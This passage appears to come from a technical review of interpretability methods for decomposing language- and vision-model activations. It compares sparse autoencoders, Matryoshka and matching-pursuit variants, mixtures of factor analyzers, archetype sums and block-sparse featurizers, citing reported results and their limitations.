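Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, one from Google and one built on Llama, using TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine similarity of 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26% to 59% of their atoms, whereas at most 15% of principal components were shared.

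The theory also implies that general latents lost to splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. In the smallest SAE, the best latent for words beginning with "a" was active on 96% of words beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in the SAE with 2,048 latents and returned to 95% in the one with 131,072. Peng and colleagues explain this with the example of a parent concept that has two children. With one latent, the SAE learns roughly the parent. With two, it learns one latent for the parent plus the first child and another for the parent plus the second, so neither latent covers both children. With three, it can represent the parent and each child separately.

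However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. This makes k hard to choose, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries became less stable as k increased. There may be no k that minimises both splitting and instability.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

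The two accounts partly describe different concepts. Peng and colleagues tested recovery of parents and children on prefixes, cities and biological species, which are categories that either apply or don't. The covering theorem concerns concepts that fill several dimensions. A circle around the origin violates the assumptions of the atomic theory, because representing it with nonnegative weights takes at least three atoms in its plane, and any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. A network could therefore contain both kinds of concept, and an SAE could recover the categories while splitting the multidimensional concepts.

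Peng and colleagues propose instead that curves can arise from ordinary atoms whose latents are correlated. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced the curves for dates and colours. This is a plausible explanation for concepts like the weekdays. But a basis for the subspace containing the curve would also reproduce it, so the result doesn't show which units the network uses.

Peng and colleagues expect the extra atoms in a wider dictionary to represent rarer concepts, while Michaud and colleagues fear that they will divide common manifolds more finely. The 70% match between atoms doesn't settle this, because a finely divided manifold has atoms near almost any direction in it. A stricter comparison matches latents by when they are active, so a broad latent that splits into narrow ones would lose its match. On that measure, 60% and 66% of latents in the two models persisted in every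 larger SAE, which counts against widespread subdivision, at least in these two models. Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested the residual streams of language models, the source of most of the evidence for curves.

### Changing how atoms are selected

Some of these problems have remedies that still use single directions. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each of which includes the smaller ones. Bussmann and colleagues used sizes from 2,048 to 65,536 and added up the reconstruction errors:

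Σₘ ‖x − (D₁…ₘ z₁…ₘ + c)‖²,

where D₁…ₘ and z₁…ₘ are the first m atoms and latents. If the atom for female names is in the smallest dictionary and the one for "Lily" is not, the general latent has to respond to "Lily" or leave an error in the small reconstruction. Absorption is still possible between atoms that first appear in the same dictionary.

On Gemma-2-2B, this design reduced first-letter absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 and the number of latents per letter from three to one. The variance explained fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. The benefit may depend on the setting. In Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison on GPT-2, with 120 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than BatchTopK on complete first-letter absorption, but somewhat better on the ten families, at 46% against 55%. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that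 nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents in different runs. To address this, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled atoms from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly retrained them, with little loss of reconstruction quality.

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, change the encoder instead. They expect the directions for a general concept and its special cases to be perpendicular, while special cases of the same concept may resemble one another. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects one atom at a time:

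1. Start with the whole activation as the residual.
2. Find the atom with the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Subtract that atom's contribution, and repeat with what is left.

Suppose the atoms are animal = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0) and cat = (0, 0.8, 0.6), and the activation for a dog is (3, 1, 0), which is 3 × animal + 1 × dog. A ReLU encoder that uses the atoms as its weights gives 3 for animal, 1 for dog and 0.8 for cat. Matching pursuit removes the animal part and then the dog part, which leaves a residual of zero, so it gives 0 for cat.

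Costa and colleagues compared methods on artificial data with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs kept parents and children apart but distorted the similarities between siblings. Matching pursuit SAEs recovered both the parent-child separation and the sibling similarities, as long as siblings weren't too similar. On four vision models, they also explained more variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active latents. Each extra step can only reduce the error, so users can change the number of active latents after training.

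Matching pursuit never revises an early choice and may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy. Costa and colleagues' results on language models are preliminary, and they don't present the method as a better SAE in general. Like the Matryoshka SAE, matching pursuit gives each latent one direction, so a concept that fills a plane is still spread over several latents.

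## Using clusters and local regions

Clustering describes an activation by its location, whereas a dictionary of directions describes it by the parts it contains. Two activations therefore count as similar when they lie close together, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, such as the identity of the current word. Clustering also lets each region of activation space have its own directions, which may help with variation that matters in only one context, such as the difference between film genres.

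### One centroid per activation

The simplest clustering method is k-means. It looks for K centroids μ₁, …, μ_K that minimise

Σₓ minₖ ‖x − μₖ‖².

K-means starts with a guess for the centroids. It then assigns every activation to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its activations, and repeats these two steps. Neither step can increase the error, but the final result depends on the initial guess.

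The code for an activation identifies only its centroid, so with 32,000 centroids it carries at most 15 bits. Every difference between activations in the same region counts as error.

A very small SAE can do a similar job. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, wanted to sort reasoning models' sentences into types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained TopK SAEs with only 5 to 50 latents, so each latent had to cover a broad group of sentences. When they trained a 15-latent SAE with five random seeds, an average of 93% of its latents matched between runs, compared with the rate of about 30% they cite for large SAEs. A short list of broad groups seems much easier to reproduce than a detailed dictionary, though each latent is still a direction with an adjustable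 strength.

### A centroid with local directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep the centroids and add a description of how activations vary around each one. They use a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. MFA assumes that an activation arises in three steps:

1. Pick one region k, with probability πₖ.
2. Draw R independent numbers z from a standard normal distribution.
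3. Compute x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centroid. The R columns of Wₖ, called loadings, are the main directions in which activations vary within the region. The noise ε is independent in each coordinate, with variances that form a diagonal matrix Ψ. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud with covariance

Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ.

The loadings keep this description small. A full covariance matrix for a 4,096-dimensional activation has about 8.4 million free entries, while ten loadings have 40,960.

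Training adjusts all these quantities to make the observed activations as probable as possible. It maximises the average logarithm of

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ),

where N is the Gaussian density. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an activation came from region k, which is called the region's responsibility:

rₖ(x) = πₖ N(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / p(x).

Suppose two equally common regions in a plane have centroids 3 apart. Along the line between the centroids, the first region has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5. Perpendicular to it, both have a standard deviation of 0.5. An activation lies on the line, 1.8 from the first centroid and 1.2 from the second. K-means assigns it to the second region because that centroid is closer. MFA gives the first region a responsibility of 0.75 because that region extends much further along the line.

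The position within a region is estimated by

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μₖ).

With one loading and equal noise in every coordinate, this amounts to projecting x − μₖ onto the loading and shrinking the result. If the variance along the loading is nine times the noise variance, the estimate keeps 90% of the projection.

The full reconstruction averages μₖ + Wₖẑₖ over all regions, weighted by their responsibilities. In practice, one region usually has most of the weight. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found in *Structuring Sparsity* that keeping only the most responsible region hardly reduced the variance explained. An activation thus splits into the centroid of its region and an offset from that centroid.

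On the 24-hour clock, twelve regions described only by their centroids have a worst error of 0.26 of the radius. Giving each region one loading along the circle cuts this to about 0.02, because a short arc is nearly straight. Five such regions can bring the worst error below 0.1. With centroids alone, that would take 32 regions.

The individual loadings have no fixed meaning. Rotating them within the subspace they span changes Wₖ but not Cₖ, so all the probabilities stay the same. Only the subspace as a whole can be interpreted, unless one adds a rule for choosing axes within it.

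### Fitting MFA to language models

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on 100 million activations each. For two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, they trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions. They gave every region ten loadings, as a compromise between detail and computation. The largest MFAs for Llama have about 1.4 billion parameters each.

K-means on 4 million activations provided the initial centroids. Completely random centroids took longer to train and often gave poor results, with the centroids bunched together. Starting from randomly chosen activations avoids the computation k-means requires and works with very large datasets, but the fit was worse.

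The mean squared errors on text from Wikipedia show how much the loadings contribute:

| Model and layer | K-means, 32,000 regions | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

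An MFA with 1,000 regions reconstructs activations at least as well as k-means with 32,000, while storing about a third as many vectors. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs reconstruct better in every setting, but their figures include two exceptions. In layer 8 of Llama, even k-means beats the SAE, so the problem there may be with that particular SAE.

Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger gap in favour of SAEs than Shafran and colleagues did. In layer 19 of Llama, MFA explained about 55% of the variance, while most of their SAEs explained 84 to 89%, so MFA's error was roughly three times as large. In layer 22, Shafran and colleagues' largest MFA had an error only about a fifth larger than the SAE's. The two groups used different SAEs and layers, which may explain part of the disagreement.

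MFA also has trouble with unfamiliar inputs because it has to assign every activation to some region, even if none fits well. Adding regions improves coverage of the training text but doesn't guarantee a good fit elsewhere.

### What the regions contain

Some regions were narrow, such as one in Llama that contained the word "National" in different contexts. Others were broad, such as one that covered film and fiction genres. To see what each part of a region represents, Shafran and colleagues moved activations towards the centroid or along a loading and noted which words became more likely. Moving towards the genre centroid made "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. One of the region's loadings did this for "fantasy" and "RPG", and another for "detective" and "espionage". For "National", the loadings separated sports leagues from government committees and historic registers.

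GPT-5-mini labeled a sample of regions and loadings. Narrow regions became more common as the number of regions grew, especially in Gemma, while most of Llama's regions stayed broad even with 32,000. Loadings more often reflected meaning in broad regions and form, such as punctuation or capital letters, in narrow ones. The region labels seem reliable, since three people and the model agreed on all 29 test cases. The loading labels are less certain, because people agreed only weakly with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement) and a different rotation of the loadings could have produced different labels.

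Clustering also splits concepts. One group of neighbouring regions covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise. Shafran and colleagues examined 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs, along with the three nearest neighbours of each. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two did in 36%, and all three did in 20%, so on average about 39% of neighbours shared the theme. This supports the idea that broad concepts extend over several regions, although a comparison with randomly paired regions would make the figures easier to interpret. Studying a broad concept therefore requires collecting its regions, just as one has to collect the atoms of a concept that an SAE has split.

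### Locating what the model uses

A stronger test is whether the parts of a decomposition correspond to something the model uses. Shafran and colleagues tested this on two tasks from the MIB benchmark. RAVEL concerns facts about an entity, such as a city's continent, country or language. MCQA is a multiple-choice task and concerns the position of the correct answer. In both tasks, they replaced selected parts of an activation with the same parts from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should.

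Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns from labelled examples which parts to replace. For PCA, SAEs and MFA, it chooses among the parts that the method has found. The DBM column below shows the result of choosing among the activation's own coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labels to learn the relevant subspace directly. The figures are percentages of successful interventions:

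| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
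| Llama | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and slightly beat DAS on continents. But the comparison is unfair to the SAEs, which had learned from general text. Shafran and colleagues trained small MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples instead of using their large ones. They tried 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for multiple choice, and reported the best settings. DBM and DAS also learn from the benchmark's examples, so MFA's five wins over DBM are better evidence. The results also depend on the layer. In layer 8 of Gemma, the SAE scored 52.8% on countries and MFA scored 41.2%.

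Shafran and colleagues also ran a test on Gemma in which they restricted DBM to centroids. The RAVEL results hardly changed, at 86, 64 and 59%, but the multiple-choice result fell from 80 to 39%. The region seems to encode facts such as a city's continent, while the position of the correct answer depends on the offset.

A single factor analyzer, with one centroid and one set of loadings for the whole space, matched MFA on RAVEL, so MFA's result doesn't establish that RAVEL needs regions. On multiple choice, the single factor analyzer scored only about 35% in both models, which Shafran and colleagues take as evidence that local directions matter. However, PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 78% and 74%. The single factor analyzer may have done poorly because it was limited to the number of loadings in one MFA region.

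### Steering and interpretability

To steer with MFA, Shafran and colleagues move an activation part of the way to a centroid:

x → (1 − α)x + αμₖ.

With an SAE, they add a multiple of an atom. They tested 250 random centroids or atoms per setting with the prompt "I think that", tried 15 strengths for each, and kept the strength that worked best. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations matched the intended concept and how fluent they were. MFA's median combined score was roughly double that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, though MFA did relatively poorly in Llama's layer 8. Naming the concept in the prompt and using ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method, both worked better than any unsupervised method.

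The gain came from a closer match to the concept. Fluency was slightly lower, at 0.84 to 0.90 out of 2 on Gemma, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for SAEs. This makes sense because moving towards a centroid partly overwrites the prompt's activation with a typical one for the theme. Adding the centroid to the activation worked much less well, with a mean score of 0.12 instead of 0.24 in one test, so a centroid seems to work better as a point to move towards than as a vector to add. Using more regions didn't consistently improve the results.

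Shafran and colleagues also measured how much of a decomposition people could interpret. For 50 activations per method, they judged whether each part made sense in context and weighted the parts by length. MFA scored 0.96 on average and SAEs scored 0.29.

These figures are hard to compare because the two methods were judged by different criteria. Students judged whether an MFA offset placed an activation near others that shared a theme absent from the farthest points in the region. For SAEs, a language model judged whether each atom's existing description on the website Neuronpedia fitted the context, so an atom with a clear meaning but a poor description would fail. The weighting by length may also favour MFA. A centroid includes whatever is common to all activations, so it is probably long, and a single positive judgement of it then accounts for much of the score. An SAE usually puts this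 common part in its decoder's offset, which the measure doesn't count. The result suggests that MFA's two parts are easier to inspect than an SAE's many, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

### One region or several concepts

The main objection to MFA is that it assigns each activation to a single region, whereas under superposition an activation can contain several concepts. Splitting the responsibility between regions doesn't solve this. A responsibility of 0.5 for each of two regions means that, under the model, the activation is equally likely to have come from either one, and the reconstruction is then an average of the two rather than their sum. Suppose two regions have perpendicular centroids u and v of length 1, and the activation is u + v. The average, ½u + ½v, misses it by 0.71.

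The number of centroids grows quickly with the number of concepts, because plain clustering needs one for every combination. Suppose the activation is the sum of a time of day and a month, with the months on another circle of radius 1 in a perpendicular plane. At a worst error of 0.26 on each circle, clustering needs 144 centroids, compared with 24 atoms or two blocks. With five such concepts, it needs 248,832 centroids, compared with 60 atoms or five blocks.

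MFA can do better than k-means here because an offset can represent several concepts. Twelve regions are enough if each covers two hours and has one loading for the time and two for the plane of the months. But the model has to learn the plane of the months separately in each region, and nothing links the twelve copies, so finding the months everywhere would require matching them up afterwards. Having ten loadings per region also limits how many concepts an offset can represent.

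Fel and colleagues tested the objection on artificial data. They placed 128 concepts in a 128-dimensional space, half of them straight line segments and half curved shapes such as circles and spheres. Each data point was the sum of four randomly chosen concepts, which allows 10.7 million combinations. For each concept, they found the best-matching part of each dictionary and measured how much of the concept's variance it reproduced. MFA's average R² was 0.38, well below the scores of methods designed for sums of subspaces.

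They then kept the subspaces MFA had learned but changed how it combined them. For each data point, they selected the best-fitting subspaces and chose coordinates in all of them together, so that the contributions added up. In some cases they also retrained the result briefly. R² rose to about 0.88, so MFA had evidently learned useful subspaces, even though its averaging prevented it from using several at once. Fel and colleagues call this method a heuristic because it abandons MFA's assumption that every activation comes from one region.

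The data in this test are sums by construction, so MFA's low score is little evidence of how often language models combine concepts by adding them. Its good results on RAVEL don't rule out the objection either, because few combinations of concepts occur when most of a prompt stays the same, and 25 or 50 regions may cover them. Ordinary text has far more combinations. MFA is therefore most promising for narrow datasets and for broad properties, such as topic, that largely determine where an activation lies. It is less suitable for finding one concept that recurs in many contexts.

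Bhalla and colleagues point out that the same restriction applies to older methods for clustering data into subspaces or manifolds. These methods give each data point a single label, but a point that contains several concepts has no single label.

### Sums of convex mixtures

One proposal keeps the landmarks of clustering but allows several concepts at once. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, studied the image model DINOv2. They noticed that the activations of an image's patches formed smooth patterns that seemed to run between a few extreme points, even after they had removed information about each patch's position. They suggest that an activation is a sum of mixtures, each from a separate group of landmarks called archetypes:

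x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ aᵢⱼ, with zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i.

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j in group i, and only a few groups are active at once. A patch showing a rabbit might combine one mixture of animals, one of positions in the image and one of depths. The mixtures in each group fill a convex region with archetypes at its corners. All the points you can get by adding one point from each region form a Minkowski sum, which is why Fel and colleagues call the idea the Minkowski representation hypothesis.

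This avoids the problem with combinations. The clock and the months need 24 archetypes, in two groups of twelve. Each group's mixtures fill a twelve-sided polygon whose edges are never more than 0.034 from the circle, so the worst error for both concepts together is about 0.05. However, like a block, each polygon includes the meaningless centre of its circle.

Attention provides a possible mechanism. An attention head combines vectors from different tokens using positive weights that sum to 1, so its output is a convex mixture. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results. Fel and colleagues prove that this total lies in a Minkowski sum of convex regions. But this holds for any transformer, whatever it has learned, and the vectors that a head mixes change with every image, so the proof doesn't show that a network has a fixed set of archetypes, or that each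 group stands for a concept people would recognise.

Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, which they describe as preliminary:

- Straight lines between two activations soon leave the region where real activations lie, but paths made of short steps between neighbouring activations stay close to it. This is largely true by construction, since those paths pass through real activations.
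- About ten archetypes per image reconstruct its patches as well as an SAE with 32,000 atoms. However, the archetypes are fitted separately to each image, while the SAE has to serve all of them. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components would do at least as well. The result shows that the patches of one image occupy few dimensions, but not that they form a convex region.
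- The archetypes fall into groups that tend to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts, though other kinds of structure could produce the same pattern.

If the hypothesis is correct, steering has a natural limit, because pushing an activation past an archetype moves it away from any real activation. Fel and colleagues suggest this could explain why steering with SAE atoms stops helping, or does harm, at high strengths. It would also fit the MFA result that moving an activation towards a centroid works better than adding the centroid to it.

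The groups are also hard to recover. For example, a rectangle is the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment, but splitting the horizontal segment into two shorter ones at any point gives the same rectangle. Fel and colleagues prove that the regions behind a Minkowski sum are generally not unique, so activations from one layer aren't enough to identify them. They suggest also using the attention weights and the separate output of each head.

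## Using subspaces as the unit

Subspace methods still treat an activation as a sum of parts, but each part is a block of atoms that switch on together instead of a single atom. A concept such as the time of day can then have its own block, while other concepts in the activation use other blocks. This avoids the main weakness of clustering, which needs a separate region for every combination of concepts. It should also reduce splitting, because a concept with several dimensions no longer has to spread over atoms that switch on separately.

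### Why sparsity should apply to blocks

These methods start from the model of Bhalla and colleagues, in which an activation is a sum of points from a few active manifolds. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues add the assumption that each manifold lies in a subspace of only b dimensions. This is stricter than assuming a low intrinsic dimension, since a curve can wind through many dimensions. An activation is then

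x = Σ D_g z_g + ε,

where the sum runs over the active blocks. The b columns of D_g are perpendicular atoms of length 1, the b numbers in z_g locate a point in the block's subspace, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate.

Decoding x means working out which blocks are active and where the point lies in each of them. Fel and colleagues derive a suitable penalty from a spike-and-slab prior, which treats these two questions separately. With probability 1 − π a block is off and z_g is zero (the spike). With probability π it is on, and z_g is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of volume V (the slab). The most probable code follows in three steps:

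1. Because the noise is Gaussian, the negative log-probability of x given the code is ‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² plus a constant.
2. Each inactive block adds −ln(1 − π). Each active block adds −ln π + ln V, wherever its point lies in the ball.
3. Adding these terms, dropping the constants and multiplying by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² ln(V(1 − π)/π).

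The penalty adds a fixed amount for each active block, regardless of the position within the block. An ordinary sparsity penalty adds an amount for every active atom, so the penalty for faithfully describing a three-dimensional concept can be up to three times that for a one-dimensional concept.

Suppose each block is active 1% of the time and the ball has a radius of 10. Using a two-dimensional block is then worthwhile only if it reduces half the squared error by more than 10.3σ². For a four-dimensional block, the threshold is 15.4σ². Fel and colleagues conclude that larger blocks must improve reconstruction enough to justify their extra dimensions. This conclusion depends on the radius, however, since a ball of radius 1 has a smaller volume in 16 dimensions than in two. The derivation is therefore a better guide to the form of the penalty than to its size.

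A block's axes are arbitrary, because we can rotate them and adjust the coordinates without changing the activation. With axes at midnight and 6 a.m., the clock's coordinates at 3 a.m. are (0.71, 0.71). With axes at 3 a.m. and 9 a.m., they are (1, 0). The L1 penalty falls from 1.41 to 1, although the activation is the same, while the norm, √(z₁² + z₂²), stays at 1. A rule for choosing blocks should therefore depend only on their norms, since every other property of the coordinates changes under some rotation. Such a rule also removes the incentive an L1 penalty creates to add an atom at 3 a.m.

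### Older sources

Fel and colleagues trace block sparsity to statistics and to models of vision. In 2000, Hyvärinen and Hoyer used independent subspace analysis to learn groups of filters from natural images. The combined energy of each group responded to an edge regardless of its exact phase, much as complex cells in the visual cortex do. To achieve this invariance, their model discarded the position within the subspace, which a block-sparse method keeps. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, penalises the sum of the norms of groups of coefficients, so whole groups drop to zero. Eldar and Bölcskei later studied when block-sparse codes can be recovered.

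Sparse subspace clustering also describes data with several subspaces, but it assigns each data point to just one of them, as the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) does. Fel and colleagues credit Vielhaben and colleagues (2023) with the first interpretability method that treated concepts as multidimensional, though that method also assigned each token to a single subspace.

*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) uses the group penalty to make an image and its caption activate the same latents. Its groups consist of paired inputs, and each atom is still a single direction. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* uses a different training objective, neighbor distance minimization, to look for subspaces, and finds many of them interpretable.

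### Three block-sparse featurizers

Finding the best set of active blocks is NP-hard, so a practical method has to approximate it. Fel and colleagues propose three block-sparse featurizers ("featurizer" is their word for any method that splits activations into parts). All three compute the code in a single pass and rebuild the activation by adding up the blocks' contributions. They differ in how they choose the blocks:

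- The vanilla version computes Wᵀx + b with a free linear encoder, divides the result into blocks and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. With blocks of size 1, it is a TopK SAE that also allows negative latents.
- The Grassmannian version, whose name comes from the mathematical term for the set of all subspaces of a given dimension, keeps the atoms in each block perpendicular and uses them for encoding too. The code for a block is γD_gᵀx, where γ is one learned number shared by all blocks. The block's norm is therefore proportional to the length of the activation's projection onto its subspace. Training gradually disturbs the right angles, but restoring them every 20 steps is enough.
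- The group-lasso version shrinks each block's norm by a learned threshold θ and removes blocks whose norm is below it. With θ = 1, a block with coordinates (3, 4) has its norm reduced from 5 to 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while a block at (0.3, 0.4) becomes zero. The number of active blocks can vary with the input. A penalty on the sum of the norms encourages sparsity, and in practice Fel and colleagues applied it only when too many blocks were active.

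None of them uses a ReLU. A ReLU would set negative coordinates to zero, confining each block to a cone. A clock block with axes at midnight and 6 a.m. could represent only the hours between them. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that removing the ReLU mattered for every version they tried.

### SASA and SMixAE

Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method for language models, called Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA). It also keeps the blocks with the largest norms, but adds a penalty that lets blocks differ in dimension. If E_g is the part of the encoder that computes block g, the matrix D_gE_g maps an activation to the block's contribution. SASA minimises

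‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_gE_g‖_*,

averaged over activations. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it transmits each direction. Penalising their sum pushes the weaker ones towards zero, so a wide block can give up dimensions it doesn't need.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in a simple case, every optimal SASA solution sends almost all of a concept's activations to the same block. They assume that the concept fills a sphere in a d-dimensional subspace, only one block may be active, each block has at least d dimensions, and the penalty is not too strong. Any part of the sphere varies in all d directions, so if two blocks share the concept, both incur a penalty for transmitting the same subspace. The L1 penalty, by contrast, favours extra atoms. The theorem covers only one concept in isolation, so it doesn't show that the encoder picks the right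 blocks when several concepts overlap.

They also argue that blocks could need less training data, but their bounds support this only for concepts with many dimensions. For a circle in a 4,096-dimensional space, at an error of a tenth of the radius and with 95% confidence, about 615,000 samples are enough to estimate the plane. A dictionary that tiles the circle with 16 lines needs at least 86 samples to reach every atom. Because 615,000 is an upper bound on the samples needed and 86 is a lower bound, comparing them doesn't show which method needs more data in practice.

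SMixAE (Francel, 2026) divides the dictionary into small autoencoders called experts. Each expert compresses its share of the encoder's output to a few numbers, and the method keeps the experts whose compressed codes have the largest norms across a batch. The encoder uses a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

### Reading a block

A block provides a norm and a position, whereas an SAE latent provides only one number. Fel and colleagues use the norm like a latent's value, to measure how strongly the concept is present. To interpret the position, they run PCA on the block's contributions D_g z_g over all the inputs that activate it, and use the principal components in place of the arbitrary axes from training.

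For image models, the first three components set the red, green and blue values used to colour each patch. In one block from the image model DINOv3, the colour changes gradually from the bottom of an arch to the top, in both viaducts and church naves. An SAE latent for arches could show where the arch is, but not which part of it a patch contains.

### Recovering known manifolds

Real activations come without a list of true concepts, so Fel and colleagues first tested on the artificial sums of line segments and curved shapes on which MFA had scored 0.38. On the same measure, the share of a concept's variance that its best-matching block reproduces, the three block-sparse featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Fitting the true subspaces gave the maximum score of about 0.99. SMixAE scored about 0.71, but reached 0.85 when they removed the leaky ReLU and chose the experts separately for each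 data point.

A TopK SAE scored only about 0.53, even with as many atoms per concept as the concept has dimensions. If the SAE tiles a circle with ten atoms, the score counts only the best two, so a low score mainly shows that the concept is spread across many atoms, not that the SAE lost half the information.

The data also suit the method very well. They are sums by construction and contain no noise, and the concepts occur independently. Each concept spans at most three dimensions and is centred on the origin. Fel and colleagues tried many settings and reported the best for each method. For the vanilla version, these were blocks of four dimensions, with exactly four blocks active at once. The test shows that block-sparse training can find this structure when it exists, which wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that networks have it.

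### Curves and lighting in image models

The image classifier InceptionV1 is a more realistic test. Researchers had found neurons in it that each respond to curves at certain angles, and later found SAE atoms that respond to the angles in between. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16-dimensional blocks and found a single block that stayed active for curves at every angle.

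As the curve in the image turns through 360°, the block's contribution traces a closed loop. A Fourier decomposition splits this loop into modes, each a sine and cosine pair. The first three modes complete one, two and three cycles per full turn, and account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, or 89% in total. The second mode repeats every 180°, which explains why some of the known neurons respond to two opposite angles.

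Any loop can be decomposed into Fourier modes, so they checked whether noise could produce the higher ones. They kept the first mode of the block's input, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy and passed the result through the same block. The second and third modes then each accounted for only about 0.04% of the variance, which rules out noise. But the higher modes could also arise because the similarity between angles falls off gradually with distance. That would produce the same ripples as in the ring of months, with shares of about 61% and 15% for the first two modes, close to those in the block. The modes are therefore probably a real part of the representation, but they needn't each have a separate function.

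The block also smooths the curve slightly. In the network's own response, the first mode accounts for 44% of the variance and the second for 26%.

Fel and colleagues searched DINOv3 for blocks that represent lighting. They rendered twelve 3D objects while moving a simulated sun, then ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions followed the sun's position. The norm of one block tracked the object's brightness at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. Both patterns held for all twelve objects, so the blocks don't simply represent a particular shape.

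Blocks also identified ImageNet classes better than SAE latents did at every sparsity level. But the comparison favored blocks, because Fel and colleagues used class labels to choose the best direction within each block, and an SAE latent has only one direction. In the image generator SDXL, they set a "pretzel" block to different values it had taken on real data, and the generated pretzels were twisted and braided in different ways. They presented these images as examples and did not measure how the method compares with steering along single directions.

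### How large a block should be

Reconstruction error can't be used to choose the block size, because it falls as blocks get larger. The contributions of all active blocks can be kept separate only if the number of active blocks times the block size is no more than the dimension of the activation. DINOv3's activations have 768 dimensions, so 64 active blocks can have at most 12 dimensions each. Fel and colleagues also compared description lengths, which were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian version.

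Researchers can also make the blocks larger than necessary and measure how much of each block the codes use. The stable rank of a block's codes is their total variance divided by their variance in the main direction. For a block with b dimensions, it ranges from 1, if the codes lie on a line, to b, if they vary equally in all directions. In DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could be because images depict three-dimensional scenes, and conclude that most concepts in the vision models they studied have two to four dimensions.

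That conclusion depends on the measure. The stable rank gives little weight to small components. For the InceptionV1 curve, it would be only about 3.4 if the two dimensions of each mode vary equally, although the first three modes alone span six dimensions. Fel and colleagues also calculated an entropy-based effective rank, which gives small components more weight. By that measure, the 16-dimensional blocks used roughly ten dimensions in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions but fewer than three in the group-lasso version, so the result also depends on the training method.

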